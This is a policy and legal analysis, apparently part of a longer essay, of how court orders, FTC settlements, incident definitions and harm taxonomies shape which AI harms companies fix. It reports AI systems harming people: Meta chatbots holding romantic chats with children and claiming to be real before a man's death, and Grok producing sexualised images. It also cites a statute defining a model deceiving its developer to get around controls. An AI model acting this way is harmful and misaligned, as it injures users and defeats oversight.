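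The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the order in *Lewis v. Casey* (1996). The trial had established only two actual injuries, both to prisoners who could not read. One had his lawsuit dismissed, and the other had been unable to file one. The Court held that a remedy may address only the inadequacy that caused the proven injury. It therefore rejected the terms on lockdown, non-English speakers and the general prison population, even though the case was a class action. Even for prisoners who could not read, it found that two instances were far too few to justify an order covering every prison.

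The Federalist Society's *Lewis v. Casey* (1997), a commentary published by a conservative legal association, welcomes this limit because it stops judges from taking over elected officials' work. It also notes that only five justices joined the part of the opinion that tied the remedy to the plaintiffs' own injuries, while eight agreed that the order intruded too far into how prisons are run. The injury requirement applies to any defendant in federal court, but the objection to intrusion would not help a technology company because it rests on respect for state prison officials.

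While *Lewis* limits which harms an order can address, the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025) limits whom it can protect. Three federal judges had stopped the government from applying an executive order on birthright citizenship to anyone in the country, not just the people, organisations and states that had sued. The Court held that such "universal injunctions" probably exceed the power Congress has given federal courts. A court may give the plaintiffs complete relief but no more, and it is not always required to give that much.

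The opinion uses the example of someone who sues a neighbour for playing loud music at night. The only workable order is to turn the music down, which also helps everyone else on the street. But their benefit is incidental, and only the person who sued can enforce the order.

In an AI case, a court might limit its order to what is needed to remedy the plaintiff's injury. Suppose a woman proves that an image generator undressed her in a photo, and that it also undresses other people and writes racist captions. Her injury supports an order to stop producing such images of her. If the company can do that by blocking requests that use her face, the order can stop there. If the only reliable method is to switch off undressing altogether, the order would also protect other people from being undressed. Either way, it would not cover the racist captions, because they did not cause her injury.

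How much an order helps other people therefore depends partly on how the technology works. The remedy tends to be narrower when a company can stop the harm for one person at a time than when the harm comes from a shared setting or model.

These limits have gaps. *CASA* leaves class actions available, so the woman could try to represent everyone the generator had undressed, although *Lewis* would still prevent the court's order from covering the captions. The Supreme Court also noted that even an ordinary injunction can control what a defendant does outside the court's territory. And *CASA* interprets a statute about federal courts, so it does not bind state courts, where many of the suits against chatbot companies are pending.

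A settlement can also go further than a judge could after a trial, as the Supreme Court held in *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986). Facebook's 2019 settlement, for example, protected characteristics that the federal statutes do not mention. But both sides have to agree, and a defendant has little reason to accept terms on a harm that nobody could prove against it. The Justice Department's 2022 settlement with Meta covered only housing ads, the subject of the government's claim.

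### How the FTC came to fence companies in

The FTC's wider power comes from a law that bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" without listing them. The test for its orders dates from a case about a manufacturer that sold overcoats under the name Alpacuna. The coats contained alpaca but no vicuna, a much rarer and more expensive fleece. The FTC found that the name misled buyers and banned it.

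In *Jacob Siegel Co. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court held that courts should leave the FTC's choice of remedy alone unless it has "no reasonable relation to the unlawful practices found to exist". The manufacturer still won, because the FTC had apparently never considered whether a label such as "contains no vicuna" would have solved the problem, and the Court wanted it to do so before destroying a valuable trade name. The decision gave the FTC wide discretion but required it to consider milder remedies.

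The phrase "fencing in" became well known through a case about Colgate-Palmolive's commercials for Rapid Shave, a shaving cream. The commercials showed a razor shaving sandpaper clean moments after someone applied the cream. The "sandpaper" was plexiglass with sand on it, and real sandpaper needed about 80 minutes of soaking. The FTC's first order seemed to ban every undisclosed prop in television advertising. After an appeals court rejected it, the FTC wrote a narrower one prohibiting fake demonstrations presented as actual proof of a claim.

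In *Federal Trade Commission v. Colgate-Palmolive Co.* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new order, which still applied to any product, not just shaving cream. The company had used the same trick in three commercials, which gave the FTC reason to expect it in advertisements for other products. The Court wrote that a company that has broken the law "must expect some fencing in". Two justices disagreed, partly because they thought the evidence did not justify such a broad order.

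The Fourth Circuit's decision in *Telebrands Corp. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2006) showed how far an FTC order can go beyond the proven violation. Telebrands sold the Ab Force, a belt that sent an electric current through the wearer's stomach muscles. Its advertisements never openly promised weight loss, but they mentioned the "fantastic" belts in other companies' infomercials, which did promise it, and showed models with well-defined muscles. Telebrands later admitted that the belt did not cause weight loss or replace exercise.

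An administrative judge wanted an order covering muscle-stimulation devices and other products connected with health, weight loss or fitness. The FTC replaced it with one covering any product or service. Telebrands would need reliable evidence before making claims about the performance or benefits of anything it sold, including its sunglasses and can openers. The appeals court upheld the wider version after considering three factors:

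- **How serious and deliberate the violation was.** Telebrands had spent over $4 million on the campaign and sold about 747,000 belts, and it had intended viewers to make the connection.
- **How easily the company could repeat the conduct with other products.** Comparing its goods to better-known ones was Telebrands' standard sales method.
- **Whether it had broken the law before.** Telebrands had signed three earlier FTC settlements without admitting fault.

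Strong evidence on one factor can make up for weak evidence on another. The judges found the first two factors sufficient and did not decide whether the earlier settlements should count.

The order in *Telebrands* covered many products but only one kind of violation. It applied to claims made without evidence, whether the product was a belt or a can opener, and would not have covered an electrical fault that burned someone wearing the belt. For an AI company, the closest equivalent would be an order covering all of its chatbots after one had deceived users. That would stop the publicized harm from recurring in a second product, but it would do little about a different harm in the first.

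Fencing-in relief can also change a company's incentives. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can seek penalties of up to a set amount ($41,484 per violation or per day in 2018) if the company breaks an order. Once an order takes effect, the company therefore risks penalties for any conduct it prohibits. If legal exposure determines what companies fix, a broader order should lead them to fix more.

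### Why LabMD requires orders to be specific

The Eleventh Circuit's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018) made broad orders harder to write. LabMD was a cancer-testing laboratory. Someone had installed LimeWire, a file-sharing program, on a billing manager's computer, against company policy. This exposed a 1,718-page file to other LimeWire users. The file held the personal information of 9,300 people, including names, dates of birth and social security numbers.

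The FTC used the incident to challenge LabMD's security as a whole, including its passwords, staff training and outdated software. It ordered the company to set up a comprehensive programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. The judges were willing to assume that LabMD's security had been unfair to consumers, but still threw out the order because it did not tell the company what to do or stop doing.

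The Eleventh Circuit used a hypothetical dispute to explain why the FTC's order against LabMD was too vague to enforce. The FTC complains that LabMD's data-security programme lacks some measure, *x*. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme does not need *x*, and the FTC's expert says it does. The order does not mention *x*, so a judge cannot tell who is right. If the judge requires *x* anyway, the FTC can return later to ask for *y* and then *z*, until the court is running the business. Punishing a company for disobeying an order it could not understand may also violate its constitutional right to due process.

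The judges suggested that a complaint about LimeWire alone might have led to a narrow, enforceable order to stop employees installing unauthorised programs. Such an order would have fixed the fault that exposed the file but left the weak passwords and poor training in place. A company that repairs the publicised harm and ignores related ones produces much the same result, but here the cause would be a court's concern for fairness.

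An order can be both broad and specific, though, such as a ban on all facial recognition in every store. *LabMD* mainly puts at risk orders to take "reasonable" care of a whole system, but those are the easiest way to cover harms that nobody has identified yet. The FTC can write a specific term about an adjacent harm only if it knows about the harm and how to prevent it. *LabMD* binds courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, although companies elsewhere can cite it.

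### Rite Aid: from facial recognition to other biometric surveillance

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters. In a December 2023 statement, the FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches and that employees acted on them by following customers, searching them, ordering them to leave or calling the police. False matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian areas than in mostly white ones. In its complaint, the FTC also accused Rite Aid of violating a 2010 FTC data security order.

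The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations. A federal court entered the agreement on 26 February 2024, and the FTC replaced its 2010 order on 5 March, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*. The new order, set out in the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*, combines a narrow ban with much wider duties:

| Term | What it covers | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
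| Ban | Facial recognition or analysis for security or surveillance, in stores and online | Five years |
| Deletion | Photos and videos from the old system, and any data, models or algorithms derived from them | Within 45 days |
| Monitoring programme | Any automated biometric system for security or surveillance | Before use, then a new assessment at least once a year |
| Information security programme | Personal information that Rite Aid collects, stores and shares with suppliers | Regular outside assessments |

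The monitoring programme is the fencing-in part of the Rite Aid order because it covers more than face matching. The order's definition of "biometric information" includes voices, fingerprints, genetics, and the way a person walks or types. If Rite Aid had replaced its face-matching cameras with software that recognised people by their walk, it would first have had to assess the risks in writing. The assessment would have had to cover any testing for errors and whether traits such as skin tone or dialect affected accuracy. The FTC also required Rite Aid to abandon any such system whose risks it could not control.

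The Rite Aid order covers more kinds of harm as well as more technology. The complaint emphasised false accusations and higher risks linked to race and gender, but the order also required Rite Aid to address stigma, severe emotional distress, and whether any harm fell disproportionately on people because of their age or disability. The FTC did not have to prove each of these additional harms separately.

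The order's monitoring duties did not cover systems used only for medical care or for identifying employees, provided that the people concerned had consented. They also would not have covered software that flagged customers as likely thieves from their purchases alone, because it would not have used biometric information, even though it could have led to the same false accusations.

The effect of these terms is hard to judge. Rite Aid had stopped using facial recognition in 2020, more than three years before the settlement, so the ban did not shut down a system in use. The company closed its last stores in October 2025, and no retest could show whether the wider duties would have prevented harm from a later system.

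No court had to decide whether the Rite Aid order went too far, because the company gave up its right to challenge it, as companies normally do when they settle. The order's terms are far more detailed than those in *LabMD*, which would have helped the FTC in court, but they still leave a judge to decide what counts as adequately addressing a risk.

### Rytr: an order that the FTC withdrew

The order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, had a different outcome. One of the tool's many features wrote customer reviews. According to the FTC's September 2024 complaint, a user could enter a few words and receive a review full of details the user had not supplied. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews. The FTC argued that Rytr had given its users the means to deceive consumers.

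Rytr settled, and the order became final in December 2024. It prohibited the company from selling any service dedicated to or promoted for writing reviews or testimonials. The ban left the tool's other features alone, but it was still quite broad because it also took the review feature away from people who wanted help writing an honest review. The FTC could have asked for a milder term, such as requiring the software to use only details the user had provided. *Jacob Siegel* suggests that such an alternative deserves at least some consideration.

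The FTC had approved the case by three votes to two. Andrew Ferguson, who dissented, objected that the complaint did not identify a single Rytr review that anyone had used to deceive consumers. He was chairing the agency by December 2025, when it set the order aside. The FTC said the complaint had not alleged enough to show a violation, since it relied on what users might do with the tool and failed to show that this had caused or was likely to cause substantial harm. It also said the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation. The Trump administration had told the FTC to review its existing orders for such burdens in its AI Action Plan of July 2025.

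The first reason would have applied to an order of any width, because without a violation there is no basis for an order. The second is a policy judgement, and another administration could make it differently. Rytr's case is therefore little guide to how wide an order may be after a proven violation. But the terms of an FTC order can depend on who runs the agency, so a company has less reason to treat such an order as permanent.

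Two other AI orders suggest that the type of legal claim matters as much as how far the order reaches beyond the proven violation. The FTC accused IntelliVision, which makes facial recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that its product was free of racial and gender bias. The order, final in January 2025, bars the company from misrepresenting how accurate the software is or how well it works for different groups. It does not require the company to make the software less biased, so IntelliVision could comply by dropping the claim. In August 2025, the FTC finalised an order against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate when a test found it 53% accurate on general text. That order also concerns evidence for accuracy claims, and does not address what happens to a student wrongly accused of cheating because of the tool.

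The FTC's cases against IntelliVision and Rite Aid involved the same technology and some of the same concerns about race. The FTC required Rite Aid to control the consequences of errors because it called the company's conduct unfair. IntelliVision only had to tell the truth, since the FTC's charge was that its claims were deceptive. Deception is usually easier to prove because the agency can compare an advertisement with the evidence behind it. A regulator that prefers deception cases will tend to correct companies' claims about their products more often than the products themselves.

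### When is a wider order justified?

Fair notice is a good reason to keep an order narrow, or at least precise, because a company facing daily penalties needs to know what would trigger them. The limits of the evidence are another reason. In *Lewis*, evidence about two prisoners who could not read did little to show whether prisoners in lockdown could file lawsuits. Similarly, an AI model that gives dangerous medical advice may handle photographs safely. A regulator that also orders changes to how the model handles photographs, without evidence of a problem there, could make the product worse for no benefit.

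Broad orders also raise the question of who should set general rules for an industry. The Eleventh Circuit recalled that in 1978 the FTC tried to use its power over unfair practices to ban all advertising aimed at children. In response, Congress refused to fund the agency, which shut down for several days, and restricted its power to make such rules. An agency that uses one incident to redesign a whole product may provoke a similar reaction and be left with less power to protect anyone.

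*FTC Consumer Protection Orders* (Villafranco and deLorimier, 2025) argues that FTC orders last too long. The FTC's own orders usually run for 20 years and those it obtains from federal courts can be permanent, which the paper says is expensive for companies and bad for innovation. It suggests limits of five or ten years, or a period that depends on the case. Villafranco and deLorimier work for a law firm that defends companies against the FTC, so they have an interest in lighter orders. But shorter periods are sensible for AI, where a detailed technical requirement may be obsolete within a year or two. The FTC can already set a shorter period for a particular term, as it did with Rite Aid's five-year ban.

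An order confined to the exact violation is easy to avoid. Under such an order, Colgate could have used its fake demonstration for another product, and Rite Aid could have switched from facial recognition to voice recognition. Narrow orders also leave victims to bring their own cases. Under *CASA*, a neighbour who did not sue over noise has to bring a new case if the noise returns. People harmed by an AI system often do not know that it was involved, which makes suing harder. Rite Aid discouraged its employees from telling customers about the facial recognition, so most of those wrongly accused could hardly have sued over it.

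These arguments are strongest for the same wrong in a new product or technology, because the original violation is evidence that the company might repeat it. They are weaker for a different kind of harm, because the violation may show only that the company was careless. For those harms, a sensible compromise is to require the company to test and report, as in Rite Aid's annual assessments. This burdens the company less than a ban and produces the evidence a regulator would need before demanding more.

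### Do later fixes count as evidence of fault?

Companies also decide how much to fix before any court or regulator issues an order, and they may worry that a fix will look like an admission of fault. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 is meant to remove that worry, partly to encourage safety improvements. If a company takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the injured person cannot use that measure, however broad, to prove negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning.

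The rule against using a later fix to prove fault has limits. A plaintiff can still use the fix for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it. The rule also covers only fixes made after the plaintiff's injury. Suppose a company adds a safeguard for eating disorders to one chatbot in May. A user whom that chatbot harmed in March cannot use the change to prove fault, but a user harmed in July by the company's second chatbot, which never received the safeguard, can use it to show that the company knew about the problem and how to address it. This gives the company a reason to add the safeguard to both chatbots, but also a reason not to add it to either.

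State rules can differ too. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's supreme court held that the state's rule against using later fixes to prove fault does not apply to strict liability, under which a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without having been careless. Many of the suits against OpenAI are in California's courts, so later changes to ChatGPT could become evidence on some claims there. OpenAI still made and publicised its October 2025 changes after the Raines had sued, which suggests that its other reasons for acting outweighed this risk.

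### How privilege discourages written reviews

Rule 407 has another gap, which may matter more for adjacent harms. Several federal appeals courts have held that it protects the measures a company takes but not the investigation that led to them. An internal report listing every weakness an incident exposed could therefore help future plaintiffs, particularly if the company fixed only some of the weaknesses.

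Companies often try to keep such reports secret through attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice, and a related protection for documents a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Neither covers a report the company would have commissioned anyway for business reasons. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on a large data breach, even though the bank's lawyers had overseen the work.

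*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on more than 60 interviews with people involved in responding to cyberattacks, including lawyers, investigators and insurers. The study found that lawyers often take charge of the investigation and tell the technical experts not to recommend improvements. Lawyers also restrict contact between the experts and the company's staff, limit who can see the findings, and sometimes ask for no written report. These precautions make it easier to claim privilege, but they can leave the people responsible for security without a full account of what went wrong.

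A similar review of an AI incident would probably favour narrow fixes. The engineers would still learn about the main harm from the news and the lawsuit. They would be less likely to hear about a related weakness that an investigator noticed, because nobody wants to create a document about a harm that has not yet led to a claim. But this is an inference from cybersecurity, and no comparable study of AI companies is known. AI incidents may also be easier for outsiders to investigate, since anyone can test a public chatbot but few people can inspect a company's network after a breach.

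Regulators can counter the incentive to avoid a written record by requiring a review. The FTC's order required Rite Aid to assess its system's risks in writing and specified what each assessment had to examine, so the company could not have avoided a record by leaving the investigation to its lawyers.

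## How incident categories and reviews decide which harms are examined

A written review like the one the FTC required of Rite Aid covers only the harms its authors look for. What they look for depends on their method, on the legal definition of an incident and on the categories in which they record harm. A fix may therefore be narrow because nobody listed the other harms, regardless of whether the law covered them.

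### What investigators find and what they fix

Researchers who study accidents in transport, industry and healthcare have long studied this problem. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) compared eight manuals for accident investigators. Each manual contained assumptions about how accidents happen, and the causes investigators found reflected those assumptions. Each cause then typically became a specific problem to solve, which the researchers call "what you find is what you fix".

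A year later, the same three researchers checked whether investigators really fix what they find. For *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010), they interviewed 22 Swedish accident investigators. Six worked in healthcare, four on road accidents, and three each in rail, shipping, nuclear power and the national work environment authority. The investigators believed that their remedies followed from the causes they had found, but their accounts of their work suggested otherwise. Ben Hutchinson's summary of the study lists the constraints they described, including these:

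- They ran short of time or money, or could not speak to people outside their own company.
- Managers did not always welcome criticism, which made it harder to examine management's part in an accident. The summary calls this "what you dare to find".
- They stopped at a fairly arbitrary point, such as three steps back from the accident or after about five fixes.
- They preferred remedies that were cheap, familiar and within their own organisation's control.
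- Some of them recommended changes that the organisation was already considering.
- In some cases, somebody else chose which recommendations to carry out.

Many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", those that already had a practical remedy, and so left out others. *Stop Rules*, an article on diving safety from The Human Diver, gives the example of a construction company whose client often pressured it to deliver. This pressure led to errors, but the company's incident reports never mentioned the client.

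The follow-up report *Olycksutredning och sedan?* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and colleagues, 2012) concluded that the choice of remedies depended only partly on which causes mattered most. It also depended on how easily investigators could think of a concrete remedy. Organisations then resisted some recommendations because of the cost, or because they did not want to follow the rules, wanted a stronger justification or did not make safety a priority. A balanced investigation can therefore still lead to fixes that address some causes better than others.

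This research makes a narrow fix weaker evidence of legal pressure, because the investigations narrowed even though none of the constraints in Hutchinson's summary is legal liability. The comparison with AI is loose, since the investigators were choosing among the causes of one accident, while an AI company chooses among several harms that may share a cause. The study is also small and relies on people's accounts of their own work. But some of the constraints apply easily to AI. For example, LAION removed the images it could get hash lists for, which looks a lot like fixing what one already knows how to fix.

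### Which events count as incidents

The definition of an incident determines which events a company must report, and may determine which ones it reviews. Sidhu and colleagues set out the main definitions.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has the broadest of the three official definitions considered here. It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of four kinds of harm:

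- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The OECD intends this as an international benchmark, and it does not oblige companies to report anything.

The EU AI Act requires some companies to report a "serious incident", which it defines more narrowly. Harm to a person counts only if it is death or serious harm to health, and disruption of infrastructure counts only if it is both serious and irreversible. A violation of rights counts only if it breaches EU law that protects fundamental rights. The definition does not include harm to communities. Companies have two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report anything else.

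This duty, in Article 73, applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring. General chatbots and image generators are not normally classed as high-risk, although the Act has a separate reporting duty for providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The Act adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 73, and the European Commission published draft guidance on the article in September 2025. The EU has since amended the Act, which may have moved the date for some systems.

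California's law on the most advanced AI models, SB 53, uses the term "critical safety incident". It covers four situations:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the files that make up the trained model) without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The statute reserves this term for risks on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
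- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York has adopted the same definition.

The table shows how the three definitions apply to harms from the Meta and Grok cases. No regulator is known to have applied them to these harms, so the answers are only the most natural reading of each text. The EU column covers only whether a harm meets the definition, not whether the company would have had to report it.

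| Harm | OECD | EU AI Act | California |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thongbue Wongbandue's death after a Meta chatbot invited him to New York | Yes | Yes, if the chatbot indirectly led to it | No |
| Romantic chats between Meta's chatbots and children | Probably | Only with serious harm to health or a breach of rights law | No |
| False medical advice that Meta's rules allowed | Once it harms someone | Once it seriously harms someone | No |
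| Racist text that Meta's rules allowed | Once it harms someone or a community | Only with a breach of rights law | No |
| Grok's sexualised images of real people | Yes | Probably, through data protection law | No |
| Grok's Nazi and terrorist propaganda | Probably, as harm to communities | Only with a breach of rights law | No |

California's definition covers none of the harms in the table. The state's legislators were concerned with catastrophes, so this is hardly a defect, but a company could comply fully and never report anything like the Meta or Grok cases.

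The OECD and EU definitions have a less obvious gap, because both require harm that has already happened. Reuters found that Meta's rules permitted racist text and false medical advice, but did not identify anyone these had hurt. Under either definition, those permissions would not count as incidents until they harmed someone. The OECD does track events that could cause harm, but classes them as hazards. Two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository, accept near misses.

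The EU definition also includes a category for rights violations, which covers only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If two edited photos are equally humiliating but only one breaches such a law, only that one can count in this category. Legal exposure can therefore affect which harms a company records before anyone there decides what to fix.

### How the main taxonomies work

A harm taxonomy is a fixed list of categories for sorting incidents. Three are in wide use, and they sort in different ways.

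The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, first classifies a harm as tangible or intangible. A harm is tangible if it is an injury, loss or damage that someone can observe. CSET also separates harms that have occurred from those that may yet occur, then sorts them into types such as physical health, financial loss and human rights violations.

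The MIT AI Risk Repository sorts by subject. It has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains:

1. discrimination and toxicity
2. privacy and security
3. misinformation
4. malicious actors and misuse
5. human-computer interaction
6. socioeconomic and environmental harms
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations

A second MIT scheme classifies causes by whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the result was intended, and whether the problem arose before or after the system was released. MIT's researchers designed both schemes for risks in general, and others later applied them to incidents.

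AIAAIC's scheme grew out of real incidents. It has separate fields for the ethical issues an incident raised, harms to people outside the organisation, consequences and responses. Popchanovska and colleagues note that it captures harms to people who never used the system. That is useful for a case like Grok's, where most victims were people in photos.

The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies because its founders assumed that reasonable people would classify the same event differently. Sidhu and colleagues argue that several taxonomies can be helpful, since one may explain why an incident happened while another describes the harm. If an incident gets only one label, that label may leave out the cause or the harm.

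The AI Incident Database's title for *Incident 624*, which concerns LAION's dataset, mentions only CSAM. According to the database's page, software gave the incident a single MIT subdomain, "exposure to toxic content". It has no privacy label, despite the medical records and photos of identifiable children in the dataset.

Besides leaving out privacy, the label is too broad, because toxic content includes hateful captions as well as CSAM. Someone who found the incident under that label and then read about LAION's repair could easily assume that LAION had dealt with hateful text too.

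The OECD also runs a monitor that collects incidents from news reports and uses AI to summarise and classify them. Its record of the LAION case, *AI Image Generators Trained on Datasets Containing Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* (2023), lists three types of harm: human or fundamental rights, psychological, and public interest. It also includes privacy among the principles at stake, but it lists children as the only affected group, which leaves out adults whose intimate images or medical records were in the dataset.

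### Coding Meta's chatbot rules

The Reuters reports on Meta describe several harms, so they show how much the choice of scheme matters. The table codes four of these harms under the CSET and MIT schemes.

| Harm | CSET | MIT domain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Romantic chats with children | Intangible; occurred, according to state attorneys general | Human-computer interaction, and discrimination and toxicity |
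| Racist text | Intangible; potential | Discrimination and toxicity |
| False medical advice | Tangible if a patient acts on it; potential | Misinformation |
| A chatbot claiming to be real, followed by a death | Tangible, physical health; occurred | Human-computer interaction |

Other coders might disagree with some of these choices, particularly for the chats with children, but any sensible coding needs at least three MIT domains. A coder who could use only one would probably choose the domain that fitted the romantic chats with children, because those dominated the headlines, and the record would then omit the false medical advice.

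The OECD monitor's record of the rulebook, *Meta AI Chatbots Allowed Harmful Interactions with Children and Spread Misinformation*, lists psychological, rights, public interest and reputational harm, and lists children, consumers and the general public as affected. It does not list physical harm, although the monitor's explanation cites Wongbandue's death as "a direct physical harm".

The death has a separate record, *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot to In-Person Meeting*, whose only harm type is "Physical (death)". The rules that allowed the chatbot's behaviour are recorded under psychological harm, so a researcher who searched the monitor for either type of harm alone would find only one of the two records.

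The record of the rulebook also contains a more serious mistake. The summary lists romance with minors, false medical information and racist content, then states that "these policies" caused harm "before being revised following media scrutiny". A reader would conclude that Meta had revised all three, but it had removed only the passages on children. Anyone relying on the monitor's data would therefore miss that Meta had fixed only the problem that made headlines.

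The AI Incident Database (2025), by contrast, describes how the harm came about as well as the result. Its title for *Incident 1180* mentions the romantic role-play, the address and the fatal fall. It also lists Wongbandue's family and other users of Meta's chatbots among those harmed. But the database had nothing to classify until Reuters published its investigation, and it added the record six days later, in August 2025, nearly five months after Wongbandue died.

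Who is listed as affected may also influence the remedy. In Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), Robert Mahari of Stanford pointed out that Wongbandue was an adult and that anyone who is lonely may be vulnerable. He worried that policymakers would focus too much on age limits. Meta's later changes mostly protected teenagers, which suggests his concern was justified.

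### What the studies of responses measured

Neither of the two large studies of responses to AI incidents tracked adjacent harms, but their methods show what a study of those harms would need.

Popchanovska and colleagues took 1,200 entries from the AI Incident Database, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from the OECD monitor. A language model read the first news article linked to each entry and extracted every response the article mentioned. It found responses in 6,902 of the 9,705 entries. A formatting error removed nine of these, and the model gave each of the remaining 6,893 up to five labels.

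Depending on the database, 30–43% of the classified entries mentioned an investigation of the incident, and 34–45% mentioned action by courts, police, regulators or lawmakers. Only 20–25% mentioned a restriction on the system or its use. Denial or avoidance appeared in 3–4%, which the researchers consider an underestimate because news outlets rarely report a company's silence.

The labels were fairly reliable. Two people independently labelled 300 entries, and the researchers scored agreement between any two coders as the number of labels both used divided by the number that at least one used. The two people scored 0.66, while the model scored 0.76 with one and 0.81 with the other. The extraction was less reliable. In a check of 375 extracted statements, about 13% did not match the article, mostly because the model had dropped a qualification such as "allegedly" or the name of whoever made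 the claim.

Other limits matter more for the question of narrow fixes:

- The first article usually appears within days, so later fixes are missing. Meta's decision in January 2026 to pause teenagers' access to AI characters would not appear in an entry based on an article from August 2025.
- News reports cover lawsuits and fines more than engineering work, so the data exaggerate the share of legal responses.
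- The labels apply to the whole entry, so they do not show which harm a response addressed. One entry concerned a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a murderer. It received a label for restricting a system, but the restriction was Apple's suspension of an unrelated news tool that the same article mentioned.
- The same incident may appear in more than one database, and the researchers did not remove duplicates.

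Xiao and colleagues used only AIAAIC, but worked from each incident's summary and the articles linked to it. They read all 1,060 incidents and picked out 671 in which someone had done more than make a statement. They developed their categories from a random 200 of these, then had a language model apply the categories to the full set. Against human coders, the model was 87% accurate on what had happened and 79% accurate on who had done it.

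The researchers found that companies changed a system's design in about 10% of incidents, and that someone removed content or recalled a product in 11%. They describe such removals as "reactive and limited in scope" and warn that similar harms may recur because the underlying flaw remains. One of their examples is the removal of Australian children's photos from training data, which matches what LAION did when it deleted the links on Human Rights Watch's list.

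Punishment was closely tied to existing law. Fines, charges, dismissals and similar consequences followed 114 incidents, and regulators or other government bodies imposed them in 101 of those. Companies made the design changes in 109 of 112 cases, but the study does not show how many of those companies were under legal pressure at the time.

One of the incidents counts against the claim that companies fix only what exposes them legally. Xiao and colleagues report that Microsoft permanently shut down its racist chatbot Tay, whereas Richards and colleagues had recorded only a blog post. The two teams used different databases, and their disagreement is a reason not to rely on any single record of what a company did.

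### A review that would reveal a narrow fix

A better review would track each harm separately. It could work in five steps:

1. **List the harms before reading the company's announcement.** Two people should do this independently and use as many labels as each harm needs. Popchanovska's two annotators chose identical labels for only 27% of entries, so one person's list is not enough.
2. **Rate each harm's severity and legal exposure.** The reviewers should do this before they know what the company fixed, so that the outcome cannot influence the ratings.
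3. **Record what the company did about each harm.** The entry should specify which products, countries and users the fix covers.
4. **Record why any harm remains.** The possible reasons include that the content is lawful, that no reliable detector exists, that a fix would cost too much, that somebody else is responsible, or that nobody examined the harm.
5. **Retest every harm.** The testers should use the same prompts before and after the fix, then repeat the test some months later.

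Enough reviews of this kind would make it easier to tell why fixes are narrow. If companies mostly left severe, easily detected harms unfixed when they carried little legal risk, that would support the claim about legal exposure. The accident researchers' explanation would fit better if harms usually went unfixed because nobody had examined them.

For LAION's dataset, part of the completed record would look like this:

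| Harm | MIT domain | What LAION did | Reason for what remained | Retest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSAM | Discrimination and toxicity | Removed 2,236 links, plus entries likely to be sexual | Hash lists cover only known images | None known |
| Photos of identifiable children | Privacy and security | Removed the links it matched to Human Rights Watch's list | LAION says the photos need to come off the public web | Listed photos gone, others not tested |
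| Hateful captions | Discrimination and toxicity | No filter mentioned in its log | None given | None known |

The fourth column is the most useful, and existing databases have nothing like it. It would be almost empty for Meta's rulebook, because Meta gave no reasons for the passages it kept. But some organisations already publish such reasons. OpenAI explained why it did not address depression separately, and Ofcom listed the duties it had set aside in its case against X and said why.

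Reviewers can also look for blind spots in how they work. Lundberg, Woltjer and Josefsson developed a method for this with incident investigators at a Swedish air traffic control organisation, who used it in a series of workshops. The researchers also produced discussion cards that other organisations can use. An AI company could look for blind spots in the same way if its reviewers kept recording that nobody had examined a harm.

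### What such a review would cost

Testing a chatbot takes fairly little work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 30% to 15%, at the usual 5% significance level, testers need about 120 prompts in each round. Testing ten harms before and after a fix would therefore take about 2,400 answers, or 80 hours of grading if a person spent two minutes on each. Long conversations, in which outside testers saw chatbots miss signs of mental illness, would take much more time. American outsiders would still have almost no legal way to test for CSAM.

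Finding people to do the work may be harder. Staff are scarce even in established safety fields, according to *The context and habits of accident investigation practices*, a survey of 108 Swedish investigators. It therefore makes sense to reserve full reviews for serious incidents and use a simple list of harms for the rest.

The legal risk is a stronger objection. A record of the harms a company knowingly left in place could, like other internal reports, help future plaintiffs, so the company's lawyers would probably try to make the review privileged or keep those harms out of it.

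Lawmakers could reduce this risk by barring the use of such reviews in lawsuits. US law already bars the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports from evidence in civil suits for damages. But victims would lose what might be their best evidence. A more modest option is to have outsiders list the harms, rate them and run most of the retests, which they can do without the company admitting anything. The company would only have to supply its reasons, perhaps in confidence to a regulator.

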